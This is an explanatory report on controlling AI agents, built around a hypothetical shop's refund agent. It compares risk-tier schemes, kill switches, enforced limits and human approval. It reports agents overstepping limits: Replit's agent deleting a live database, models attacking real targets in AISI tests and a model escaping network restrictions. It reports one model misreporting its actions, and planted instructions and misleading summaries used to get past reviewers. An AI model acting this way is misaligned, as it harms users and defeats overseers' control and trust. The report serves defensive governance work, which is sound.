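The Act can be much stricter than an autonomy scale. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, has agents that score and rank job applicants, while recruiters decide whom to shortlist and hire. That is roughly Gartner's Level 2, but the Act generally treats software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk. The refund agent, by contrast, pays out money on its own, but the Act does not list refunds among its high-risk uses, so the high-risk duties probably would not apply.

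In the United States, NIST has issued voluntary guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the programme that NIST began in February 2026 to promote standards for agents and research on their security. Two relevant documents followed in October. (Both call AI "super intelligence", a term that a September executive order requires US agencies to use.)

On 16 October, NIST and two US security agencies published ten practices for handling AI incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but deployers can use them too. They include having ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and using independent outside auditors. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that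 organisations should confirm they have contained a problem before letting agents resume work.

The practices define an incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. An unauthorised payment can count, but the practices treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed. If a customer tricked the refund agent into paying this way, the shop would lose money, but the loss would not count as an incident. The shop should therefore use a broader definition when it decides what staff must report.

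The other document, from 27 October, covers agents' identities and permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises its advice as giving agents minimal, temporary and revocable access, involving people when the stakes rise, and keeping records that the agent cannot alter. Organisations apply the principles according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use, so a deployer would still have to work out its own tiers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

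### Whether a kill switch is a baseline

ARC introduces the kill switch at the medium tier. Gartner mentions only its automatic equivalent, the circuit breaker, and not until Level 4. PPC Land's account of the Berkeley profile links emergency shutdown to L4 and L5, but also says a manual method must remain available as a last resort. IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend having some way to interrupt an agent, but don't limit this recommendation to a tier.

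ARC is closer to IMDA on kill switches than it appears. Its low tier excludes any agent that can change a record, so in effect ARC requires a kill switch for every agent that acts.

The need for a separate off switch is less obvious at Gartner's Level 3, where a person approves every action and can stop the agent by refusing. But if an attacker got around the approval step, or a tired clerk approved everything, the shop would need another way to cut the agent off from payments. Cancelling the agent's login credentials can do this, and it is simple enough that I see no good reason to reserve the switch for the top level. The incident response plan that Gartner asks for at Level 3 could include it.

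Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the Berkeley profile for treating shutdown as a single event. By the time someone stops an agent, it may have passed tasks and credentials to other agents that keep running. The article recommends combining a kill switch with rollback, isolation, controls on messages between agents, and caps on how often an agent acts and how much it spends.

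The article partly advertises its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, and it seems to overstate the profile's weakness. PPC Land reports that the profile covers both partial and complete shutdown and lets operators restrict particular capabilities. But the article's point about delegation is good. It would be sensible to require a manual switch for every agent that acts, and also automatic breakers and coordinated shutdown for agents that direct other agents or act too fast for people to follow.

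### Where human approval belongs

ARC lists basic human oversight as a low-tier control. Gartner requires the most approval at Level 3 but none for individual actions at Level 4, where the agent is least supervised.

Gartner puts an agent that asks before every action at a lower level because it counts as less autonomous. When a deployer moves an agent from Level 3 to Level 4, it removes those approvals and has to compensate with other controls, such as continuous monitoring and circuit breakers. This approach makes sense if the replacements work about as well as the approvals did, but Gartner offers no evidence that they do.

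It seems better to require approval for particular actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. System designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, without input from the agent.

Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, works roughly this way. It can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. This approval can be permanent for a project or a command, though a suspicious variation triggers a new request. Oddly, the more dangerous kind of action can get the longer-lasting approval, presumably because developers run the same commands so often that they would soon stop reading the requests.

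The Berkeley profile suggests checkpoints based on how long an agent has run unsupervised or how many calls it has made to other software. Stanford Law School objects that the agent may already have made the important decisions by then. If the refund agent paused for review after every 100 refunds, it would pay out about $4,000 before anyone looked. This is a strong objection to using such checkpoints alone for payments, although they could still catch an agent stuck in a loop. PPC Land reports that the profile also calls for human approval of external communications.

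### Whether higher tiers add to lower ones

Gartner says that Level 2 includes all the Level 1 controls, but IT-Online's account does not repeat this for Levels 3 and 4. Liu and colleagues do not say whether ARC's tiers are cumulative. On a literal reading of those tiers, a high-risk agent would have third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, but no logs, behavioural boundaries or kill switch.

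Each risk tier should keep most of the controls from the tier below it and add its own. An outside auditor would have little to examine without logs, and monitoring is much less useful if nobody can stop the agent.

A few controls from lower tiers should not carry over to higher ones. Continuous monitoring makes a lighter form of monitoring redundant, a full impact assessment would cover everything in a quick review, and approval of every action is incompatible with Level 4 by definition. A deployer using either scheme could avoid the ambiguity by listing every control for each tier and giving a reason wherever a higher tier omits one that a lower tier has.

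### Agents that are too risky to deploy

ARC and Gartner offer controls for every agent, no matter how dangerous. The strictest control in either is board approval, which ARC may require before a high-risk agent is deployed.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they also explain how to control high-impact actions such as deleting critical records. The two pieces of advice are easier to reconcile if the restriction is temporary, and the agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and planning for unexpected behaviour until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They also want safeguards that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier activities by itself. Their audience includes operators of critical infrastructure, for whom a failure could be far worse than a wrong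 refund, so an online shop could reasonably allow its agents to do more.

Other limits depend on the action, the product, the degree of autonomy or the use. Dayos does not let its agent handle security changes or production deployments. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, in its default form for financial transactions or other critical work, because it launched with limited security controls. Mitchell and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. The EU AI Act bans certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring, whatever controls the system has.

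A tier scheme probably needs an explicit option to refuse deployment. Without one, a team that has completed the checklist will expect permission to launch, and a reviewer will find it awkward to object that the residual risk is too high.

### The refund agent under three schemes

The refund agent is high risk under ARC and at Level 4 under Gartner because it pays most customers without human approval. Singapore's framework does not grade it, but the relevant recommendations are fairly clear. In the table, higher tiers are assumed to keep the controls of lower ones where the controls are compatible.

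| | ARC, high tier | Gartner, Level 4 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Documentation, third-party validation and possibly board approval | Functional, security and accuracy tests, staff training, an incident plan and a clear owner | Tests of the whole refund process, then a gradual rollout |
| Limits | Behavioural boundaries | Scoped data access and enforced limits on actions | Only the access that refunds require, enforced by software |
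| Human role | Basic oversight | Review of exceptions, logs and totals | Approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Monitoring | Audit logs and continuous monitoring | Usage logs and continuous monitoring | Logs and alerts, with priority for financial transactions |
| Stopping and undoing | Kill switch | Circuit breaker and rapid rollback | A way to take the agent offline, and a halt for serious alerts |
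| Telling outsiders | Reports to regulators | Absent | Notice to customers that they are dealing with an agent, and a human contact |

The ARC column depends heavily on the assessor. Liu and colleagues rate their sample transaction agent as medium risk, so it would not need third-party validation, continuous monitoring or regulatory reports. They add that medium is arguably the lowest suitable tier for any customer-facing transaction agent, which would include the shop's.

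Under Gartner's scheme, the shop could move the agent to Level 3 by having clerks approve all 1,000 refunds a day. The shop would then need approval records, but Gartner would no longer call for a circuit breaker or rollback. If clerks approved only the 50 refunds above $200, the agent would fall between Levels 3 and 4. Treating it as Level 4 is safer, since the other 950 refunds would still go out without approval.

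IMDA's advice is also open to interpretation. It gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that might need approval, which could cover all 1,000 refunds. But its autonomy levels include agents that ask for approval only before payments above a set amount, so a $200 threshold would also fit.

The shop would have to choose the numbers itself under any of the three schemes. If it set a circuit breaker to trip at $1 million a day, it could claim to have the control Gartner recommends, but the agent could pay out 25 times the normal daily total before anything stopped it.

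## Setting behavioural boundaries

A behavioural boundary works best when it is specific enough for software to check. For example, a payment system can enforce a $200 limit on refunds, but not an instruction to be careful with them.

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) suggests writing each rule in seven parts: who acts, the action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the record it leaves and the person who owns the rule. For example, the shop might have a rule that the refund agent could refund a customer's order if the amount is $200 or less. Otherwise, the payment system would send the request to a clerk and log the decision. The head of customer service would own the rule.

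The rules best suited to this treatment, according to Koch, prevent harm that is hard to undo, depend on facts available before the action, and need little judgement. For a purchasing agent, a rule that it may order only from approved vendors meets all three conditions. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not, so Koch leaves it to the system's design, audits and human review.

### Permissions, lists and limits

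Setting boundaries usually starts with least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. When an insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both because its permissions allow both. The refund agent only needs to read orders and call one function of the payment system, so it should not be able to edit a customer's account or delete anything.

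Giving each agent its own identity also keeps permissions narrow. If the refund agent shared a login with the shop's delivery agent, that login would need the permissions of both. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing all agents in a central register and refusing access to any not on it.

IMDA adds a rule of thumb that an agent acting for a person should never have more authority than that person. This works well for an employee's assistant but not for the refund agent, which talks to customers who have no authority to issue refunds. Security engineers call the resulting weakness the confused deputy problem, in which someone without a permission gets a trusted program to use its own. The shop can apply IMDA's rule to data by letting the agent see only the current customer's orders, but it has to set the agent's payment limits separately.

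Lists of permitted tools and recipients narrow the agent's options further. An allow list permits only the items on it, so it also blocks things its author did not think of, which a deny list would let through. When Google and three Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a web browser, planted instructions sometimes led an agent to arbitrary web addresses. IMDA suggests a list of approved websites as one remedy. For refunds, the recipient list is probably the most valuable, and it should contain only the card or account that paid for the order.

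Limits on amounts and rates cap the damage from actions that are otherwise allowed. The refund agent issues about 42 refunds an hour on average. A limit of 100 an hour would leave room for busy periods, and together with the $200 cap it would hold the worst possible loss to

100 × $200 = $20,000 an hour.

That is half of a normal day's refunds, so the shop would also want to limit the hourly total. A $5,000 limit would be three times the hourly average.

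Terminal 3, a data privacy company in one of IMDA's case studies, sets such a limit anew before each monthly run of its payroll agent. The human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks anything outside them. The salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. The case study has no figures on how many improper or legitimate payments this blocked.

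Isolation is a backup for when the other limits fail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping high-risk agents apart from one another and denying agents write access to their own logs. A fully isolated refund agent, however, could not do its job of sending money to people outside the organisation.

### Instructions and enforced limits

IMDA prefers limits that software enforces because an agent can ignore an instruction. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* explains that an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, while removing the permission makes it impossible, at least by that route.

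In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite being told to change nothing without permission. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. The agent's access allowed the deletion, so the instruction was the only limit. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which is an enforced limit. Lemkin's account is a single case and does not show how often agents ignore such instructions.

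The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how often agents take unsanctioned actions, although in a very different kind of work. In late July 2026 it ran one cyber-security exercise 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that it could measure what the models could do. In 10 runs (8%), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real targets on the internet, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so the models differed widely, which the average does not show. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer developer into accepting malicious code, which a human reviewer rejected.

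Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but a live internet connection still let them reach outsiders. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is now adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring to its tests. The 8% figure should not be applied to ordinary business agents, because the tested agents had an attack to carry out, unlike most refund agents, and deployers would normally leave the filters on.

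The follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to how deployers write limits. It recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. An instruction not to harm real people works only if the model recognises when it applies and then follows it, and Mythos 5 often failed to do one or the other. By contrast, a payment system that rejects refunds above $200 enforces that limit however the agent interprets the situation.

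More explicit wording does not solve this either. In separate simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, sometimes continued its attacks after AISI told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Even so, deployers shouldn't assume that newer models will stay within written limits better than older ones.

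On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

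Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This trade-off matters to deployers because they are paying partly for persistence, but an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish a job will probably also run into its limits more often. OpenAI did not give failure rates, so the decision shows that it considered the risk too high for release, but not how far the model was from an acceptable level.

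Instructions are still useful because they reduce the number of bad attempts and because some risks are too varied for fixed rules. IMDA gives the example of harmful content, where a second model that screens the text may work better. The shop could use such a model to check the tone of the agent's replies, while ordinary code enforces the payment limits.

### One refund through a policy check

Enforcement usually happens as the agent's request passes from the model to a tool. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a gateway that puts every request through six steps. For example, if a customer writes that a $180 coat arrived torn, the agent might ask the gateway to refund $180 on that order.

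1. Format: the request must contain a valid order number and an amount. A request to refund "the full price" would fail here.
2. Permission: the gateway looks up whether the requester may issue refunds. Pan and Hou check the permissions of the person who started the task, but the shop would have to check the agent's own, because the person is a customer.
3. Scope: the order must belong to this customer and this shop.
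4. Risk: the gateway scores the request, and holds a medium or high score until a person confirms it. The shop's $200 limit fits here, and $180 is below it.
5. Duplicates: if the agent has already sent this request, perhaps because the first reply was slow, the gateway does not pay again.
6. Execution: the gateway makes the payment and records the result.

None of these steps can establish whether the coat was torn, so a refund to a customer who is lying would still pass. The shop makes two wrong refunds a day, and most of them would probably pass too, because they average only $40. Boundaries stop the agent from doing things it should never do and cap the cost of its mistakes, but they don't make its ordinary decisions more accurate.

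The gateway must also be the only route to the payment system. If the agent has its own payment password, or can choose whether to call the gateway, it can skip the check. Pan and Hou say that bypassing their gateway is "architecturally impossible", but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats complete enforcement as an unsolved problem for agents that can write and run code, because they might reach a tool directly. The refund agent does not need to run code, so the shop can avoid most of this problem by not allowing it to.

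The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deciding centrally whether to allow each request, so that a permission stops working as soon as it is withdrawn. They also recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A customer could get around the $200 limit by splitting a claim, for example into three $200 refunds on different orders. The duplicate check would not catch this, because each request is different.

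The shop needs a cumulative limit. If *x* is the proposed refund and *S* is what the customer has received over the past 30 days, the rule is to refuse automatic payment when

*S* + *x* > $200.

The first refund passes because it brings the total to only $200. The second would bring the total to $400, so the payment system holds it for a clerk. The customer can therefore get at most $200 without review.

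*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* generalises this by defining a policy as a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken, the action it proposes, and a shared record of relevant facts about all agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it cannot express rules that depend on the amount, such as the $200 limit per refund, or on earlier steps, such as the cumulative limit.

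The history of a single conversation may not show every refund, because the customer could ask for the three refunds in three separate chats, each of which looks like a first request. The running total therefore belongs in the shared record, where a second refund agent would also find it. The system must check and update the total in one operation, or two requests that arrive together could both be checked against the old total and both pass.

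In another case, an agent may need permission to read customer records and to send email, but emailing those records to an outsider would be a data breach. The paper's policy for this scores every outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has handled, whatever the message contains. If that data is at level 3 on a scale of 4, the message scores 3/4, or 0.75.

When several policies apply, the paper combines their scores π₁, π₂ and so on into one:

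*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

Two policies with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Any policy that scores 1 makes the total 1, so low scores on other policies can't dilute a firm rule. However, the formula treats the policies as independent, and twenty policies that each score 0.05 give a total of about 0.64. A deployer that writes many vague rules could therefore block a lot of harmless work.

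The paper's objective accounts for this by maximising useful work while keeping expected violations within a set limit, since a system that blocked everything would have no violations but also no value. The paper also notes that software can keep a few running values, such as the total paid, the most sensitive data handled and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole history at each step. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so how well such policies work on real agents remains to be tested.

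Cumulative limits also affect honest customers. If someone returns three $90 items in a month, the third refund would go to a clerk. The shop could raise the limit or shorten the period, but either change would let a dishonest customer take more. The right setting depends on customers' normal return patterns, which the shop can find in its past orders before deploying the agent.

### How boundaries tighten from tier to tier

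Neither ARC nor Gartner's scheme lists specific limits for each tier. The table applies the advice above to three versions of the shop's agent, using invented settings.

| | Low tier: answers staff questions about the published returns policy | Medium tier: drafts refunds for clerks | High tier: issues refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search only | Read orders, write drafts | Read orders, request payments through the gateway |
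| Data | Public pages | The order in question | The order in question, with card details hidden |
| Identity | Its own, read-only | Its own, with no payment rights | Its own, with a short-lived credential for each payment |
| Amounts | None | No draft above the order's value | $200 per refund and per customer over 30 days, plus an hourly total |
| Recipients | Staff | Clerks | The original payment method |
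| Isolation | No outside connections | Internal systems only | Separate from other agents, with no write access to logs |
| Policy check | Fixed permissions | Each draft | Each request, with running totals |

Least privilege and a separate identity appear in every column because a low-tier agent is low risk only as long as it cannot take higher-risk actions. If the search agent ran under a manager's login, it could in principle issue refunds, and its tier would be wrong. Cumulative limits take more work because someone has to define the totals and maintain the shared record. It therefore makes sense to reserve them for agents that can do serious damage by repeating an action.

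### What enforced limits prevent and cost

Measurements are scarce, and the most detailed ones don't separate the effect of enforced limits from that of other controls. Pan and Hou compared versions of their system on 537 real tasks from a business software platform that uses it. An agent with no governance completed 62.4% of tasks, with a 12.8% rate of unreviewed high-risk errors. With the full system, completion rose to 88.9% and the rate of these errors fell to 0.5%. The average task took 22.4 seconds instead of 18.5, at about the same cost.

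Besides the gateway, the full system includes a second agent that reviews plans, a third that checks results and a fourth that repairs failures. Removing only the reviewing agent raised the error rate to 6.3%, which suggests that the reviewer accounts for nearly half of the improvement. No version had the gateway alone. The error measure also favours the full system, because an agent without a reviewer will take more unreviewed actions, whether or not they do harm. The researchers were testing their own product, so an independent trial might find a smaller benefit.

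Koch also cites ToolSafe, a system that checks an agent's actions step by step. Under attack, it reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, which still leaves about a third of them, and improved the completion of legitimate tasks by roughly 10%.

Both systems help agents finish more tasks, plausibly because they do more than block actions. An agent that learns why a request failed can correct it and try again, and one that ignores an attacker's instructions can get on with its real task. A simple cap has neither benefit. The shop's $200 limit reduces its automation by 5% so that a clerk can check the largest refunds.

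Enforced limits can also have gaps. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train without internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that incomplete or outdated allow lists can give agents access they should not have.

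A deployer can look for some of these holes before launch, without relying on the agent to misbehave. The shop's staff could use a test copy of the payment system and the agent's own credentials to request a refund of $201, a refund to a different card, and two simultaneous $200 refunds to one customer. If any forbidden payment goes through, the system isn't enforcing the limit.

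## Placing human approval where it counts

When the payment system holds a refund above $200, a clerk has to decide whether to pay it. This review helps only if the clerk can tell a bad request from a good one and has time to check.

A deployer can have people approve every action, approve selected actions, approve the agent's plan before it starts, or check a sample of actions afterwards. The table matches each choice with the agents it seems to suit.

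| What a person checks | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, beforehand | Agents that take a few serious actions a day, or a high-tier agent in its first weeks | Reviewers stop reading as the volume grows |
| Selected actions, beforehand | High-tier agents, and medium-tier agents that can change or send things | Harm can hide among the actions nobody selected |
| The plan, beforehand | Medium-tier agents doing long jobs with many steps | The agent may depart from the plan |
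| A sample, afterwards | Low-tier agents, and routine actions of higher-tier ones | The harm has already happened |

These pairings rest on judgement, not on trials, although Dayos treats its IT tickets in much the same way.

### Choosing the checkpoints

IMDA recommends four kinds of checkpoint for human approval. The first covers high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in areas such as healthcare or law, and anything that could make the organisation liable. The second covers irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments. The third covers unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median. The fourth covers actions that users choose themselves, for example purchases above a certain amount.

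The shop could use all four. A clerk might approve refunds above $200, refunds that the shop could not cancel later, and refunds much larger than other customers received for the same item. The jewellery manager might also ask to see every refund on a ring. Because payments count as irreversible, the shop has to decide how much it is willing to pay out without human approval.

A checkpoint can let a person do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who changes the details before the action goes ahead. For example, a clerk could cut a $600 refund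 to $400 if the customer returned only some of the items.

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the reviewer might also have to write down a reason before approving or rejecting them. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse by default, so a large refund requested at 3 a.m. would wait until morning.

With Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, an organisation can relax the default approvals for file edits on a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site, and set stricter ones for a project with access to passwords or live systems. The same edit may therefore need approval only in the higher-risk project, where a mistake would do more damage.

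CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, it proposes a database backup and tells the user where the copy will go and that the original will not change. This helps, but a user who cannot read the command has to trust the explanation. The Singapore Consensus mentions work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to get past reviewers. The shop's payment system, not the agent, should therefore supply the amount, order and destination shown on the clerk's screen.

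With plan approval, the reviewer makes one decision about a whole job instead of approving each action. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People seem to engage more with plans, but they may reject many of them because the agent misunderstood the request or because they prefer a different approach, not because of safety concerns.

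The plan may also differ from what the agent does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to its later actions. A deployer that relies on plan approval therefore needs software that stops the agent when it departs from the plan. Plan approval would add little for the refund agent, since each of its jobs is a single payment.

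### The clerk's workload

If a clerk needs one minute per refund, approving all of them takes

1,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 16.7 hours a day,

which is more than two full-time jobs. Approving only the 50 refunds above $200 takes 50 minutes and leaves 950 unseen. (The 30-day limit per customer would send the clerk some extra requests.)

If mistakes are spread evenly, 1.9 of the 2 wrong refunds each day are among the 950, and they cost the shop a little under $60. The large refunds include only one mistake every ten days, but their size brings the average cost to just over $20 a day.

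Suppose clerks cost $20 an hour and never miss a mistake. Approving everything would cost $333 a day to save $80. Approving the large refunds would cost about $17 to save a little over $20, so it would barely pay for itself.

The better reason for the checkpoint is that it can limit losses on the rare day when something goes badly wrong. If a fault made every refund wrong, the agent would issue about 19 small refunds on average, worth roughly $600 in total, before the first large one reached the clerk. An alert clerk could then stop the agent long before the loss reached $40,000. But the clerk would never see the errors if a fault affected only small refunds, or the claims if a group of fraudsters each asked for $150.

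The shop can partly cover this gap by checking a random sample of small refunds the next day. A sample of 50 takes another 50 minutes and usually contains no mistakes, because at an error rate of 0.2% the chance of finding even one is about 10%. If the error rate rose to 2%, however, the chance would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

on the first day and about 95% within three days. The sample recovers very little money, but the shop would learn fairly quickly if the agent had become less reliable.

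### Why reviewers miss mistakes

These sums assume that the clerk notices a wrong refund. Decades of research suggest that people who supervise reliable machines often miss their mistakes.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for information and thinking it through. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives the standard distinction between two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's bad advice, for example when a clerk approves a refund that the agent should not have proposed. A related problem is complacency, where a person monitors the system too little and performance suffers.

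Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both problems in 2010. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises their work as showing that a lack of attention plays a central role in each. Both also tend to increase when the workload is high, which is when a deployer most wants to hand work to an agent.

Reliability has a similar effect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies in which both experts and novices became complacent, especially with highly reliable systems. In one of them, people caught more failures when the system failed more often, but still did worse than people working by hand. People checking the refund agent, which is right 99.8% of the time, may therefore become complacent too.

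Experiments with AI agents have found similar problems. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent through six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the built-in checks did not catch. One program, for example, failed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes (39%).

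In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the code beyond running the built-in checks, but in 23 of those they took only a general step, such as rerunning the supplied example. Entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, would have exposed the billing mistake. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a mistake but did not recognise it.

When participants left a mistake unfixed, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. A deployer therefore can't use reviewers' stated confidence to judge whether approvals work.

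The tasks were short and artificial, and one participant said they felt low-stakes. People might check more carefully when their own money or job is at risk, but they would also have many more requests to review.

To test how the number of approval requests affects human review, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval with an automatic check.

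### What users do with approval requests

Anthropic's usage data suggest that many people stop reading approval requests or try to avoid them. Users accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August figures. A high approval rate proves little by itself, though, because most requests are probably safe and a careful user would approve those too.

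The settings people choose are more informative. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own standing permissions for shell commands. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with approvals bypassed.

Users seem to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users give the agent more freedom without stepping in much more often. Usage figures alone can't show whether experienced users have learned which work needs watching or have stopped paying attention.

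If each approval request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention, asking for fewer approvals could be safer than asking for all of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of reviewer attention, but did not test it on people.

Anthropic's catch rates allow a rough estimate for the shop, assuming clerks behave like the testers. A clerk who read only the 50 large refunds would catch 17% of the mistakes among them and save about $3.40 a day. A clerk who read all 1,000 would catch 17% in the first 50 and 5% after that, or 5.6% overall, and save about $4.50 a day. Reading everything would save slightly more money, but take twenty times as long and make the clerk only a third as likely to catch a large mistake. Asking for fewer approvals is safer only if the requests that still need approval include the worst mistakes.

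### Letting software check first

Software can screen requests without getting tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers.

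The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. This probably understates what people can contribute, because a reviewer who sees a few difficult cases a day might do much better than one who has just clicked through 50 routine ones.

The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded the user's request. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

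This supports having software screen every refund at the shop and a clerk check the large ones. The screening model would need a separate test on refunds, since the 89% figure comes from a test on shell commands.

### Whether oversight rules give false comfort

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, drew a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence. He argued that people mostly can't do what oversight rules require, so the rules make flawed systems seem acceptable without fixing them. A vendor can sell an unreliable system by promising that a person will have the final say, then blame that person when the system fails.

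Mitchell and colleagues share much of this worry. They argue that supervising AI agents wears down the skills that supervision needs, because people practice the task less and pay less attention. The EU AI Act expects people overseeing high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias, but Mitchell and colleagues say such rules barely address whether anyone realistically can. If a developer trained an agent on users' approvals, careless ones could also teach later versions to produce work that looks convincing and is easy to skim. They argue for this possibility in a position paper and don't test it.

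They do think better-designed checkpoints would help. They suggest having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. A clerk could read the customer's claim and choose an amount before seeing what the agent proposed. Another suggestion is to group related actions, which might let a clerk notice that four refunds belong to one split claim. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the agent.

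The evidence that redesign works is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Feedback may work better. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 51% of hidden mistakes after seeing how their first three programs had done, up from 28%, though practice could explain some of that increase.

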